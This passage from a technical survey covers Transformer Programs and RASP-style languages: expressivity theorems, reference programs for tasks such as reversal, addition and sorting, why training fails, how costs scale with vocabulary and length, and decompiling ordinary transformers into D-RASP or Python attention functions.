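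Yang and colleagues prove the match by translating every such transformer into a version of RASP that has only true-or-false values, and back again. They also prove that, with one common form of masking, $k+1$ layers can detect $k+1$ a's in a row while ignoring any c's between them, but $k$ layers cannot. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves that $D+1$ layers of hard attention are enough for brackets nested at most $D$ deep.

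### What carries over to Transformer Programs

Hahn's theorem places no limits on positional information or on the computation inside layers, so it covers Transformer Programs that have only categorical heads. However, the theorem is about strings of unlimited length, and a Transformer Program has a maximum length. A large enough network can solve any task on a finite set of inputs. The theorem therefore implies that categorical programs for parity or brackets need more layers or heads as the maximum length grows, but it doesn't rule out a program for 16 brackets. The categorical programs of Friedman and colleagues labeled more than 99% of brackets correctly at that length, which is consistent with the theorem.

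Numerical heads remove the limit, because they add up every match instead of reading one. To compute parity, a numerical head counts the 1s and a lookup table turns the count into "even" or "odd". This takes one layer and a table with $N+1$ rows for strings of up to $N$ symbols. Neither Hahn's theorem nor the AC⁰ bound applies to a Transformer Program with such heads.

The match with star-free languages applies only partly to Transformer Programs. Under a causal mask, a categorical head reads the nearest earlier match, the kind of attention Yang and colleagues prove sufficient for these languages. But their heads can test any combination of true-or-false variables, while a head in a Transformer Program compares one variable with one other, so the same computation may take more heads or layers. Their depth result assumes a network that cannot count, so it doesn't establish how many layers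 a Transformer Program needs.

### Reference programs

These theorems rarely give the size of a program for a particular task. Lee and colleagues therefore built correct programs by hand from the parts of a Transformer Program. In the table, $V$ is the number of different symbols and $n$ is the number of digits in each number to be added.

| Task | Layers | Categorical heads per layer | Numerical heads per layer | Method |
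|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 1 | 0 | 1 | Count equal symbols |
| Reversal | 2 | 1 | 0 | Find the end, compute the mirror position, copy |
| Sorting | 3 | 0 | $V$ | Count each value, add up the counts, look up the answer |
| Dyck-1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | Track the balance and match brackets |
| Dyck-2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | The same with two kinds of bracket |
| Addition | $n+2$ | 1 | 0 | Pass carries from column to column |
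| Frequency ranking | 2 | $V$ | $V$ | Find counts and first positions, look up the answer |

Addition needs many layers because a carry may have to pass through several columns. In 468 + 537, the units add up to 15 and generate a carry. The tens and hundreds each add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one. The program first lines up the digits and classifies each column as generating, blocking or passing on a carry. It then moves the carry information through $n$ layers, here three, and combines it with the column sums to give 1005.

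These sizes are sufficient, but smaller programs may exist. A trained network with as many layers and heads may still be unable to represent the same program, because its variables also need enough values and its lookup tables enough inputs. For six symbols, the final table in the ranking program has 13 inputs (six counts, six first positions and the requested place in the output), while the tables in Friedman and colleagues' networks have two. The ranking program's final table also grows very quickly with the number of symbols.

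### The reversal program

Friedman and colleagues chose reversal to study why training fails. The solution they had in mind, adapted from one by Weiss and colleagues, needs two layers with one head each:

```
length  = aggregate(select(tokens, tokens, key == END), positions)
targets = length - positions
output  = aggregate(select(targets, positions, ==), tokens)
```

The first head finds the end symbol and copies its position. A lookup table subtracts the current position from that number, and the second head copies the token at the resulting position. For "abcd":

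| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Token** | start | a | b | c | d | end |
| **`length`** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **`targets`** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **`output`** | end | d | c | b | a | start |

All of this fits the restrictions on a Transformer Program. The first head's predicate matches every query value to the end symbol, and the second head's predicate matches every number to itself.

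In the experiment, the vocabulary size and maximum length were both 16. Friedman and colleagues set some parts of a two-layer network to this solution, started the other parts at random, and trained the network for 100 epochs. The contents of the lookup table and the final classifier always started at random. The table shows what else did, with the token accuracy of three runs:

| Also random at the start | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
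|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.9% | 99.9% | 80.8% |
| Which variables the lookup table reads | 95.1% | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| First head's predicate | 99.1% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| First head's variables | 35.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |
| Second head's predicate | 37.9% | 40.3% | 18.5% |
| Second head's variables | 17.1% | 13.7% | 20.2% |
| Everything | 23.2% | 23.6% | 24.1% |

The network can learn the subtraction, which takes a table of up to 256 entries, but it has trouble learning attention. Friedman and colleagues conclude that it fails as soon as one attention component is initialized randomly. Their results are slightly better than that, since one run learned the first head's predicate and reached 99.1%. The other two runs with the same setup did about as well as the worst run with all the attention set by hand.

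The first predicate may be easier to learn because its rows can improve separately. Once the rest of the network works, accuracy rises immediately each time training sets another symbol's row to match the end symbol.

The second predicate has to agree with the lookup table, whose output values are arbitrary labels. If 3 and 7 were swapped in the table's outputs, the program would still work as long as the predicate changed to match. With 16 labels there are $16!$, or about 20 trillion, equally good ways to pair them. When both parts start at random, different rows may settle on different pairings, much like the ring of variables that trapped gradient descent in TerpreT. Setting the predicate by hand fixes the labels in advance, which would explain why the table was learnable in the first row of the results and mostly not in the fifth.

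Training that starts close to a correct program can also do worse than training that starts at random. When only the second head's variables were left to learn, all three runs did worse than every run that started entirely at random.

This was one task with three runs per condition, and the networks seem to have had no spare heads, which usually help gradient descent. But larger networks fail on reversal too. The best one Lee and colleagues found has four layers of 16 heads, far more than the reference program needs. Given 3, 1, 3 to reverse, it outputs 3, 3, 3.

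The bracket tasks gave a similar result. Lee and colleagues trained six-layer networks to match the depth of their reference programs. Each layer had eight categorical and eight numerical heads, whereas the reference programs use one categorical head and two or four numerical ones. None of the ten networks solved its task. If having too few layers had been the main problem, the extra layers should have helped more.

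### Supervising the intermediate steps

Transformer Programs normally learn from final answers alone. If the correct algorithm is known, one can also train a network on what each step should produce, as Reed and de Freitas did with execution traces in 2015.

In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) tested this with ordinary transformers on the parity task. ALTA is a programming language and compiler like RASP and Tracr, but it adds loops by applying the same layer repeatedly. One of its parity programs works from left to right. In each layer, the next position takes the result on its left and flips it if its own bit is 1. For the input 1, 0, 1, the results are 1, 1, 0, and the final 0 means that the number of 1s is even. The program needs only seven rules for strings of any length, but it needs one layer for every position after the first.

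A second version finds the left neighbor by numbered position instead of a relative rule such as "one to the left". A third program uses a single layer to count the 1s and looks up whether the count is odd, with a separate rule for each count.

Shaw and colleagues recorded every step of these programs on strings of up to 20 symbols and trained networks to reproduce the steps. They compared these networks with eight ordinary transformers that saw only the final answers. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

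| Training | Up to 20 symbols | 21 to 40 symbols | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of the relative program | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steps of the numbered program | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Steps of the counting program | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Final answers only | 100% | 49–65% | 48–52% |

One of the eight transformers had 40 layers with shared weights and relative positions, enough to run the seven-rule program on all these strings, but it reached only 54% on the longer ones. The networks with relative positions behaved more like the counting program, which needs 31 rules for counts of up to 20 but far fewer layers. Training apparently tended to produce a shallow solution rather than one with few rules.

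The two failures with full supervision have a different cause. Strings of up to 20 symbols never use the rule for a count of 23 or the code for position 30, so the data contain nothing from which to learn them. Shaw and colleagues express this through a training loss for the feed-forward layer:

$$L(\theta) = \alpha\lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \sum_n \big\lVert f(\theta,z_n) - f(\hat\theta,z_n)\big\rVert_1$$

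Here $\hat\theta$ holds the compiled weights, $z_n$ is a state that occurs in training, and $f$ is the layer's output. If no training state triggers a rule, its weights do not affect the sum, and the penalty on large weights favors shrinking them to zero. For $\alpha$ below 1, the compiled weights are provably a strict local minimum under changes to one weight at a time if and only if fitting the training data requires every rule and every condition in each rule. Even then, training is not guaranteed to reach that minimum.

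Their experiment also leaves out the hardest part of the reversal task, learning the attention. They compiled the attention from the known program and trained only the feed-forward layer, so perfect accuracy with the relative program gives little evidence about whether supervision can teach attention.

*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) comes closer to testing that. Its networks run algorithms on graphs, such as finding the shortest path between two points. Each node is in one of a finite number of states, uses hard attention to read from one neighbor, and then moves to a new state. The same layer runs at every step. Training anneals the choices over the same temperature range as for Transformer Programs.

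Rodionov and Prokhorenkova supervised the state after every step but did not specify which neighbor a node should read. After training on graphs of at most 16 nodes, the networks got every test graph right for six algorithms, on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes and from five random starts. Because the number of states is finite, they could also check every transition and guarantee correctness for graphs of any size. So gradient descent can learn hard attention when it has a target for each step. During training, each step also starts from the correct state, so an early mistake doesn't affect later steps.

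They then removed this supervision for breadth-first search, which explores a graph in order of distance from a starting node. Two node states and two edge states are enough for a correct solution, but across a range of settings no network reached a perfect validation score. The best ones used their states to number the distances, which fails when a graph has more distances than the network has states.

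Anyone who can supply the correct steps could also compile the algorithm, but supervising those steps might still help show what goes wrong in training. In the reversal program, for example, supervising `length` and `targets` would determine the labels that the lookup table and the second head have to share.

### Is optimization the main obstacle?

There is strong evidence for Friedman and colleagues' argument that the network can represent a solution for reversal but training fails to find it. Training finds most of the solution once the attention is in place. Even then, one run in three stopped at 80.8%, so starting close to a solution does not guarantee reaching it. The bracket results suggest the same, although nobody has shown that the six-layer reference programs fit into the networks that Lee and colleagues trained.

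A better optimizer would not have been enough to fix other failures. The histogram program that could not output a 7 had the same problem as ALTA's missing rules, and different training data fixed it. Training can also fail by losing a nearly perfect soft solution during annealing, which a better search for soft solutions would not prevent.

Addition is harder to classify. The reference program needs four layers to add two-digit numbers, and the final networks of Lee and colleagues have four. But the reference program pads both numbers to the same length and always writes a leading digit, even if it is 0. The trained networks have to handle numbers of different lengths without padding, and nobody has written a four-layer program for that version. Position coupling, a technique that gives digits with the same place value the same position label, did not help. Average token accuracy was 90.87%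 with it and 91.61% without.

The claim that programs can be written but are not learned has the least support for frequency ranking, the task with the lowest accuracy after all the changes to training. The only reference program for this task depends on a table with far more inputs than a trained network's tables have. Until someone writes a correct program with two-input tables and the usual number of layers, the failures on this task could come from optimization, the restrictions on the network, or both.

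## How cost grows with vocabulary and input length

Most of the algorithmic programs so far handle strings of at most eight or sixteen positions. For a larger problem, training must adjust more weights, conversion must list more table rows, the program has more lines of code to read, and checking every possible input takes longer. These four quantities grow at very different rates.

### Predicates and tables

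During training, an attention head has one score for each pair of query value and key value. If both variables have $k$ values, its predicate has $k \times k$ scores, or 64 for $k = 8$. With one-hot tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a single head would need

$$50{,}000 \times 50{,}000 = 2.5 \text{ billion}$$

scores. At four bytes each, they fill 10 gigabytes, and the Adam optimizer that Friedman and colleagues use keeps two more numbers for every score. An ordinary attention head avoids this because it reads vectors of a fixed length, whatever the vocabulary. Only the table of word vectors and the output classifier grow, in proportion to the number of words.

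The gates require all variables to have the same cardinality, so the largest variable sets the size of the others. Even a head that compares two positions would need 2.5 billion scores, unless the designer decided in advance that the head could not read tokens.

After training, each query value keeps only one key value, so 50,000 pairings replace the 2.5 billion scores. A head that matches every word with itself still needs 100,000 lines of code, because each of its 50,000 branches takes two lines and none can be merged.

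The lookup table for a feed-forward layer grows faster with vocabulary size than the network it replaces. A network with two one-hot inputs, one one-hot output and a hidden layer of width $d$ has about $3kd$ weights, where $k$ is the number of values each variable can take. The table has $k^2$ rows, or $k^\ell$ if the layer reads $\ell$ variables. With 50,000 values and 64 hidden units, training would adjust about 9.6 million weights, but conversion would have to run the network on 2.5 billion pairs of input values.

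The size of a table for counts depends on input length, not on the vocabulary. The largest possible sum is $N$ in the first layer, $N^2$ in the second and $N^l$ in layer $l$, so a table with two of these sums as inputs can need $(N^l+1)^2$ rows. The table shows the growth when cardinality, length and vocabulary size are all equal.

| Quantity | Formula | Size 8 | Size 16 | Size 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
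| Scores in one predicate | $k^2$ | 64 | 256 | 4,096 |
| Possible predicates for one head | $k^k$ | 17 million | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{115}$ |
| Rows for two categorical inputs | $k^2$ | 64 | 256 | 4,096 |
| Rows for two first-layer counts | $(N+1)^2$ | 81 | 289 | 4,225 |
| Rows for two second-layer sums | $(N^2+1)^2$ | 4,225 | 66,049 | 17 million |
| Strings of full length | $V^N$ | 17 million | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{115}$ |

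The rows for sums are upper limits, since many of the sums cannot occur. Memory is not an obstacle at size 16. The number of possible predicates is a better guide to how much harder the search becomes.

### Splitting a word into several variables

Factored embeddings avoid the quadratic growth with vocabulary. With $m$ variables of $k$ values each, a program can distinguish $k^m$ words, so a vocabulary of $V$ words only requires $k$ to be about $V^{1/m}$. The program for finding names uses four variables of 32 values, so each predicate has 1,024 scores. With one-hot tokens for the same 10,000 words, each predicate would need 100 million. Four variables of 15 values would be enough to distinguish 50,000 words.

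The embedding still grows with the vocabulary. At 128 scores per word, a 50,000-word vocabulary requires 6.4 million scores, which is manageable. The finished program keeps four labels per word.

Because rules refer to groups of words, even some simple ones are hard to express. A single head can no longer find an earlier copy of a word, only an earlier word from the same group. If 32 groups were equally large and words fell into them at random, a word would share its group with at least one of 30 others about 61% of the time, so the head would often stop at the wrong word. Using four heads, one for each variable, does not solve this, because they may stop at four different positions.

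Factoring the input also doesn't stop the classifier from growing with the number of possible outputs. In the program for finding names, the classifier has 6,624 weights, one for each combination of 23 variables, 32 values and nine tags. If it had to choose among 50,000 words instead, it would have 36.8 million weights, which is too many for anyone to read, though a computer can store them easily.

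### Doubling both sizes

To test larger problems, Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum length from 8 to 16, then also doubled the vocabulary from 8 to 16, and trained new networks for each setting. They compared Transformer Programs with standard transformers and searched for the best number of layers and heads for both.

On most tasks, both Transformer Programs and standard transformers got somewhat worse with longer strings and worse again with the larger vocabulary. The Transformer Programs declined much more, and in the hardest setting they fell more than 50 percentage points behind the standard transformers. Because the standard transformers also got worse, the tasks must have become harder to learn from the available data, but that explains only part of the Transformer Programs' decline.

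Two student projects, one by Sochirca and colleagues and one by Menon and Beloglazov (*Modular Counts, Smarter Programs*), repeated the test without standard transformers. The column headings give vocabulary size and maximum length, and the scores are in percent.

| Task | Sochirca, 8 and 8 | 8 and 16 | 16 and 16 | Menon, 8 and 8 | 8 and 16 | 16 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 99.95 | 99.92 | 99.93 | 99.95 | 99.92 | 99.94 |
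| Sorting | 99.98 | 99.12 | 88.09 | 99.90 | 91.82 | 79.70 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.07 | 74.75 | 53.76 | 72.95 | 72.20 | 54.05 |
| Double histogram | 64.11 | 81.74 | 71.30 | 99.88 | 64.48 | 50.89 |
| Reversal | 99.74 | 62.84 | 42.06 | 99.71 | 72.00 | 41.83 |

Menon and Beloglazov describe their scores as whole-answer accuracy on inputs larger than those in training, but the scores are probably token accuracy after retraining, as in the other project. A program has no rules for symbols it has never seen, yet theirs count 16 symbols almost perfectly, which makes their description hard to believe.

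Larger vocabularies and longer inputs hardly reduce performance on the histogram task, because its predicate only has to match each symbol with itself and training can learn each row separately. Performance drops most on reversal. Results on the double histogram task vary so much between runs that they are weak evidence about the effect of vocabulary and input length.

Larger tables cannot fully explain the losses. Sochirca and colleagues set the cardinality equal to the maximum length, so their predicates already have 256 scores when the length is 16 and the vocabulary is still smaller. Raising the vocabulary to 16 leaves that number unchanged, yet reversal loses another 21 points and sorting another 11. The network has to learn rules for more symbols within tables of the same size.

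Training on a larger task also covers a much smaller share of the possible inputs. The sorting task of Lee and colleagues has size 8, counting the special tokens, and 19,530 possible inputs. By the same count, a task of size 16 has 13 symbols and 14 places, which makes about $4.3 \times 10^{15}$ inputs. A network can do well on the smaller task by fitting nearly every input it will be given, but on the larger one it has to learn a rule.

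Sochirca and colleagues raised the number of examples from 5,000 to 100,000, which improved accuracy only in some cases. On reversal with the longer strings, accuracy rose from 41% to 78%. With the larger vocabulary as well, it rose from 36% to 55% at 50,000 examples and was 51% at 100,000. Accuracy on frequency ranking stayed at about 50% in that setting.

The Adaptive Transformer Programs of Lai-Dang and colleagues reached 83.11% on reversal with longer strings and 59.35% with both sizes doubled, both higher than either student project got with the original method and its usual amount of data. On sorting with both sizes doubled, they reached 87.6%, slightly below the 88.09% that Sochirca's team got with the original method.

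Menon and Beloglazov gave the network a count, at each position, of how often each symbol had occurred so far. With vocabulary and input length both doubled, this raised accuracy on the double histogram from 50.89% to 98.14%, but with only the length doubled, accuracy fell from 64.48% to 55.56%. They used one random start, so luck may explain part of both changes. Accuracy on reversal, which doesn't depend on counts, stayed at 44% in the hardest setting. The method also adds one variable per symbol, which is harmless for 16 symbols but would mean 50,000 extra variables for a large vocabulary of words.

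### The ranking table

For frequency ranking, the only reference program has a table that grows much faster than $k^2$. It has to cover the possible combinations of the $V$ symbols' counts and first positions, and Lee and colleagues estimate that its size grows roughly as

$$N^V$$

$N^V$ is about 17 million for $V = N = 8$ and $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for $V = N = 16$. When the two sizes are equal, $N^V$ equals $V^N$, the number of full-length strings, so the table is about as long as a list of every string with its answer. The table is much shorter than that list only when long strings use few symbols. For example, with two symbols and 100 positions, $N^V$ is 10,000, while there are about $10^{30}$ strings.

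Lee and colleagues do not claim that their construction is the smallest possible. Its table grows as $N^V$ because it does everything in one step, and the task may not require such a table. A program could instead compare the symbols two at a time. Sixteen symbols form 120 pairs, and a table that compares two counts of up to 16 has 289 rows, so these comparisons would take about 35,000 rows. The program would also need tables to break ties and combine the results, and probably more layers.

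### Layers instead of rows

Splitting a computation into small steps keeps the tables short but makes the network deeper. The reference program for addition, for example, would need 22 layers for 20-digit numbers.

A better construction may exist here too. Electronic adders often combine the carry information of neighboring columns into blocks of two, then four, then eight. A Transformer Program could probably do the same, since each step needs only a small table and a head that reads from a fixed distance away. Twenty columns would then take five steps instead of 20.

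Loops would keep the code short even when the number of steps grows. Shaw and colleagues used the loops in ALTA to write a program that adds numbers of any length, and longer numbers take more time but no more weights or rules. They compiled the program from handwritten code, so it doesn't show that training would find one like it.

The Discrete Transformer has a similar limit. Its arithmetic units normally read two numbers each, so combining $N$ numbers takes at least $\log_2 N$ layers, and updating a state at every position may take about $N$. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that depth may have to grow with sequence length when information comes from many positions. A plain sum is an exception, because the output layer can add any number of variables. However, the network then needs a head for each number it fetches from another position.

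Their experiments mostly avoid this growth, because the sequences have length 10 and often include earlier answers, which summarize what came before.

The Discrete Transformer avoids the extra size that large categorical variables require, since it stores a value between 0 and 50,000 in one coordinate, just as it does a value between 0 and 7. This works for quantities but not for words, because word 317 in a vocabulary does not lie between words 316 and 318 in any useful sense.

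### Optimization or enumeration

Better training could help with reversal, since a small correct program exists at size 16. It could also remove unnecessary code. For adding the last two numbers, the smallest working Discrete Transformer network produced a 22-line program, while one network with four layers produced 108 lines. When Zhang and colleagues penalized large output weights in another four-layer network, its program shrank from 78 lines to 22.

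The cause of the drop in accuracy is less clear for sorting. The reference program uses one numerical head per symbol in each layer, so it needs 13 heads per layer for a vocabulary of 16 that includes three special tokens. The search by Friedman and colleagues allowed at most four. A smaller correct program may exist, but until someone writes one, the drop could come from networks that are too small as well as from poor training.

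Other problems would remain even if training always found the best program. A predicate would still list a partner for each query value, a table would still have a row for each combination of inputs, and the list of positions would still end at the maximum length. Avoiding these problems requires changing the language the network must use to express its rules. The rule `key == query - 1`, for example, is as short for 8,000 positions as for eight. Zhang and colleagues extract rules of this kind. The graph networks of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could handle much larger graphs than those in training, partly because their rules refer to a node's state and never to its number.

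Some growth is unavoidable in any language. A program that treats 50,000 words differently has to store something about each of them.

Checking the programs also gets harder as inputs grow. Testing a sorting program on all $4.3 \times 10^{15}$ inputs of size 16 would take about 135 years at a million per second, and the solver that Lee and colleagues used timed out on one program at length eight. A better optimizer might produce simpler programs that are easier to prove correct, but it would not reduce the number of inputs.

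### The largest programs so far

The largest vocabulary in a trained Transformer Program appears to be 10,000 words, and the longest inputs are sentences of 64 words. Friedman and colleagues reached both figures in 2023, and Lai-Dang and colleagues used the same limits in 2025. On algorithmic tasks, the maximum input length is still 16.

The networks have grown more than the inputs. In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained networks for the bracket tasks with six layers, each with 16 heads and eight lookup tables, for a total of 144 components. With 16 values per variable, the 96 heads have 24,576 predicate scores in total. Their addition networks have four layers, each with 24 heads and eight tables, for a total of 128 components. One of their ranking programs has 96 components and 2,145 lines of Python, not counting the classifier's weights, although its inputs have at most seven symbols.

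No one has yet trained a large network of this kind with a large vocabulary. The best program for finding names handles 10,000 words but has only 18 components, while the networks with 144 components process strings of two or four different brackets.

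## Recovering programs from ordinary transformers

Ordinary training, without gates, predicates or annealing, can also produce a transformer that runs a short program. That program is hard to find because nothing in ordinary training keeps its variables separate. Huang and colleagues recover such programs from small models built like GPT-2, which tests whether the restrictions on a Transformer Program are needed.

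### Rewriting the network in D-RASP

The target language, D-RASP (short for Decompiled RASP), keeps `select`, `aggregate` and element-wise operations but brings them closer to a real transformer. `select` returns a number for each pair of positions instead of true or false, and `aggregate` turns these numbers into weights with softmax. Another operation, `project`, converts a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

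The rewriting starts from the fact that a transformer's input is a sum of two parts. Let $t_i$ and $p_i$ be one-hot vectors for the token and the position at place $i$. The network starts with $x_i = E t_i + P p_i$, where $E$ contains the token vectors and $P$ the position vectors. A head with query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ then gives places $i$ and $j$ the score

$$x_i^\top Q^\top K x_j = t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j$$

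Each bracket is a table with meaningful rows and columns. The first has a row for every query token and a column for every key token, regardless of the network's width. Each of the four terms becomes a `select`. The head then averages tokens and positions separately, which gives later layers two new variables.

Layer normalization makes the program harder to recover because it divides each vector by its own standard deviation, so every part of the sum affects all the others. Huang and colleagues replace this divisor with a constant. If the replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program computes exactly what the network does.

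For a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer, the exact program has 16,201,616 lines, because it has a separate variable for every path that information can take. The number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 at the start to 20,000 after the fourth. Each head in the fourth layer compares all pairs of the 2,000 variables it can read, which takes about four million lines.

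### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues find the lines that matter by training a gate on each connection. The gate either lets the real signal through or replaces it with a learned constant. The loss grows with the number of connections that remain and with the difference between the pruned model's outputs and the original's. They start with whole connections between heads and layers, each of which stands for many lines of code, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines.

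They then try to replace the remaining matrices with named primitives, such as `k == q` or `k == q-1`. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the 16-million-line program shrinks to three lines:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits     = project(a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

The empty list means all scores are zero, so softmax gives every position the same weight. For "abbc", leaving out special tokens, `a1` contains the shares 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for a, b and c. The second line passes these shares on as scores, and b's is the highest. A one-layer network trained on the same task has a 56-line translation, which shrinks to an equivalent program.

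Another program handles brackets nested at most four deep, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. At each position, it has to list the symbols that may come next. It takes the same kind of average, including the start token, and an element-wise step then compares the shares. After "aaab", the start token has a share of 1/5, a has 3/5 and b has 1/5. The program allows another a if

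$$\text{share}(a) - \text{share}(b) < 4 \cdot \text{share}(\text{start})$$

which holds here, since 2/5 is less than 4/5. It allows b because there are more a's than b's, and it would allow the string to end only if the two shares were equal. The start token occurs exactly once, so it serves as a unit for turning shares into counts, just like the marker in the hand-written histogram program. In this case training found the trick by itself.

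A network that copies strings without repeated symbols uses the same two steps as the in-context learning program of Friedman and colleagues. The sorting network takes distinct numbers and outputs them one at a time. It attends most to the smallest number larger than the one it just output, so after 4 it attends mainly to 9 in the list 10, 15, 4, 9. A Transformer Program's predicate could not express this pattern, because it matches each query value with a single key value.

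### Short programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues expected to find short programs only in certain networks, because of a conjecture about length generalization, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed that a transformer is likely to have this ability under three conditions:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
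- The solution is a short program in RASP-L, a version of RASP that limits how programs may use positions.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on them.

Networks trained to count from one given number to another on sequences of up to 60 numbers did so almost perfectly up to length 150. A possible explanation is that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. If that program also works on longer inputs, the network would too.

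Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each length $n$, this learner picks a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length $n/2$ and whose number of layers and heads, weight sizes and similar quantities are close to the minimum. If a single algorithm of a suitable kind solves the task at all lengths, then for large enough $n$ the chosen transformer is also correct up to length $n$. They used C-RASP to identify tasks that have such an algorithm.

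Real training does not follow this procedure, and the theorem doesn't specify how large $n$ has to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable bound on the necessary training length exists for C-RASP programs in general.

C-RASP has, however, predicted length generalization well. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) determines which regular languages (those that a finite-state machine can recognize) have a C-RASP program. In the paper's experiments, this classification predicted length generalization better than earlier ones did. It also separates very similar tasks. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols performed very differently on longer strings depending on whether the strings consisted of the blocks ab and bbaa or the blocks ab and aabb.

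All of this concerns what networks get right. Zhou and colleagues explicitly did not claim that the trained weights resemble those of a compiled program. Decompilation could show whether they do.

### Which networks yield a program

The networks in the decompilation experiments have up to four layers and vectors of up to 256 numbers. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They count a decompilation as successful if the program's match accuracy is at least 90%, meaning that on at least 90% of inputs it makes the same predictions as the network at every scored position.

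The best network generalized to longer inputs on eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, and the method found a program for all eight. It found none for the other three tasks (parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols). Networks generalized on 14 of 17 formal languages, and the method succeeded on nine of those 14 and on none of the other three.

The method can also find a program for one network but not for another trained on the same task. For copying strings without repeats, it found a short program for a two-layer network that got 99.1% of the longest strings right. It found no program for a four-layer network that was perfect up to length 50 but got all of the longest strings wrong.

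Part of this contrast comes from the test, which requires a program to match the network on long inputs too. A network that fails on long inputs may produce erratic outputs that no short program could imitate. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but failed on longer inputs, and required a match only up to length 50. The method then worked for three of them. The other three apparently solve the short inputs in some complicated way.

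The link between generalizing to longer inputs and yielding a program is also weaker across random starts. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, two of ten networks yielded programs, although none reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs. When the task was to copy strings in which no pair of neighboring symbols repeats, all ten networks generalized but only seven yielded programs.

The five failures on formal languages probably have more than one cause. In all five, the network was perfect at every tested length but depended on real layer normalization. One language consists of brackets nested at most three deep. Since the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, a short algorithm surely exists for three, and either this network does not use it or the method fails to find it. Another of the five languages has no C-RASP program, so the theory predicts this failure. The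 network's perfect score on that language is surprising, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their test inputs were too easy.

### Attention heads imitated in Python

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could reduce to a short RASP program, because its training data are too varied, though parts of it might. Hayes and colleagues work on language models one attention head at a time and accept approximations.

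Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a Python function for each attention head, working from examples of the head's strongest links between tokens. It could revise each function once, after seeing where the function did best and worst. The 1,664 functions, which covered every head in four models, cost about $150.

To compare a head's attention weights $A$ with a function's output $\hat A$, Hayes and colleagues use their overlap:

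$$\text{IoU}(A,\hat A) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

Suppose a head always puts 0.7 of its weight on the first token and 0.3 on the previous one, while the function puts all its weight on the first token. The overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%, although the function picks the token that the head weights most.

With the best available function for each head, the overlap averaged 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, though an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The best function was usually one that Claude had written for a different head, as happened for 96% of heads in GPT-2 and nearly all in TinyLlama. In TinyLlama, the functions written for the heads themselves averaged only 28% overlap. Much of the fit therefore comes from searching a large collection of generic patterns, so a function's code may poorly explain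 why a particular head attends as it does.

The patterns still have to be reasonably accurate. Replacing 5% of TinyLlama's heads with a simple positional pattern raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, far more than the Python functions did. On six multiple-choice tests, Hayes and colleagues found no significant loss after replacing up to 30–40% of heads. But each test had only 200 questions, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the tests could have missed a modest loss.

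### Comparison with constrained training

| | Transformer Programs | D-RASP | Python attention functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with the network** | Exact up to the maximum length | At least 90% of sampled inputs, 95% on average | 69–79% average overlap in three language models |
| **Parts in the code** | All | All parts that survive pruning | Attention patterns of some heads |
| **Largest network** | 6 layers, 144 components | 4 layers, 256 dimensions | 28 layers, 672 heads |
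| **Length of code** | 160–892 lines on the original tasks | As little as 3 lines | One function per head |

Constrained training has the advantage that its code matches the network exactly, so a proof about the code can carry over to the network. It also always produces code, even when the network has learned the task badly. On binary addition, Huang and colleagues got no program, while Lee and colleagues could extract an exact program even from an imperfect adder.

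Both Transformer Programs and D-RASP cover the whole computation, but a D-RASP program can leave much of it unexplained. In the published D-RASP programs, named primitives replaced only 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of feed-forward operations. A person has to interpret the rest from matrices or sample inputs and outputs. The Python functions cover much less of the computation because they replace only attention patterns.

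Only the Python functions have been applied to models with billions of weights, which was possible because they are inexact and have incomplete coverage. The largest D-RASP networks are no deeper than many Transformer Programs, but they take much longer inputs, up to 150 symbols compared with 16 in the algorithmic tasks for Transformer Programs.

Line counts exaggerate how much shorter D-RASP programs are than Transformer Programs. The counts for Transformer Programs include library functions and write out every rule, while a single D-RASP line can refer to a large matrix. The sorting task has a vocabulary of 150 numbers, so the matrix used by the D-RASP program's one `select` has at least 22,500 entries. The copying program is a fairer example of short code because it uses named primitives for all its operations.

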